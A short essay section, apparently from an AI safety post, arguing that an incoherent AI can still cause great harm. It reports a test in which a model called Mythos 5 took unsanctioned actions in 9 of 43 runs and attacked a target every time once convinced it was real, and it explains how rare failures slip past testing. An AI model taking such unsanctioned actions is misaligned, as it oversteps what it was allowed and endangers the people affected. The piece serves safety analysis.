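### Why a disunited system can still do great harm

A more intelligent but less coherent agent can permanently overpower a less intelligent but more coherent one if the gap in intelligence is large enough, so this result is not reassuring. A nematode may be more coherent than a human by the survey's standard, but an orca would be much safer living beside nematodes than beside humans. Despite their conflicting aims, humans build roads and helicopters and change the world around them far more than any other animal does.

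A model can also behave inconsistently across attempts but very consistently within one. If we treat the 43 runs of the AI Security Institute's test as attempts at a single task, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in 9 of them give an error-incoherence of 0.79, which looks like a hot mess. But in the replays that began just before the attack, with all the evidence that the target was real, the model attacked every time, for an error-incoherence of 0. The model started down that path in only some runs, but was entirely consistent once it had. Hägele and colleagues said they hadn't studied consistency within a single attempt, which is close to what these replays show.

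Scattered failures are also harder to find in testing. If a model always does the same wrong thing in a given situation, a single test of that situation will expose it. If the model does it in only 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 74 per cent chance that 30 test runs will all miss it. People who then run the model a million times in that situation should expect about 10,000 failures.
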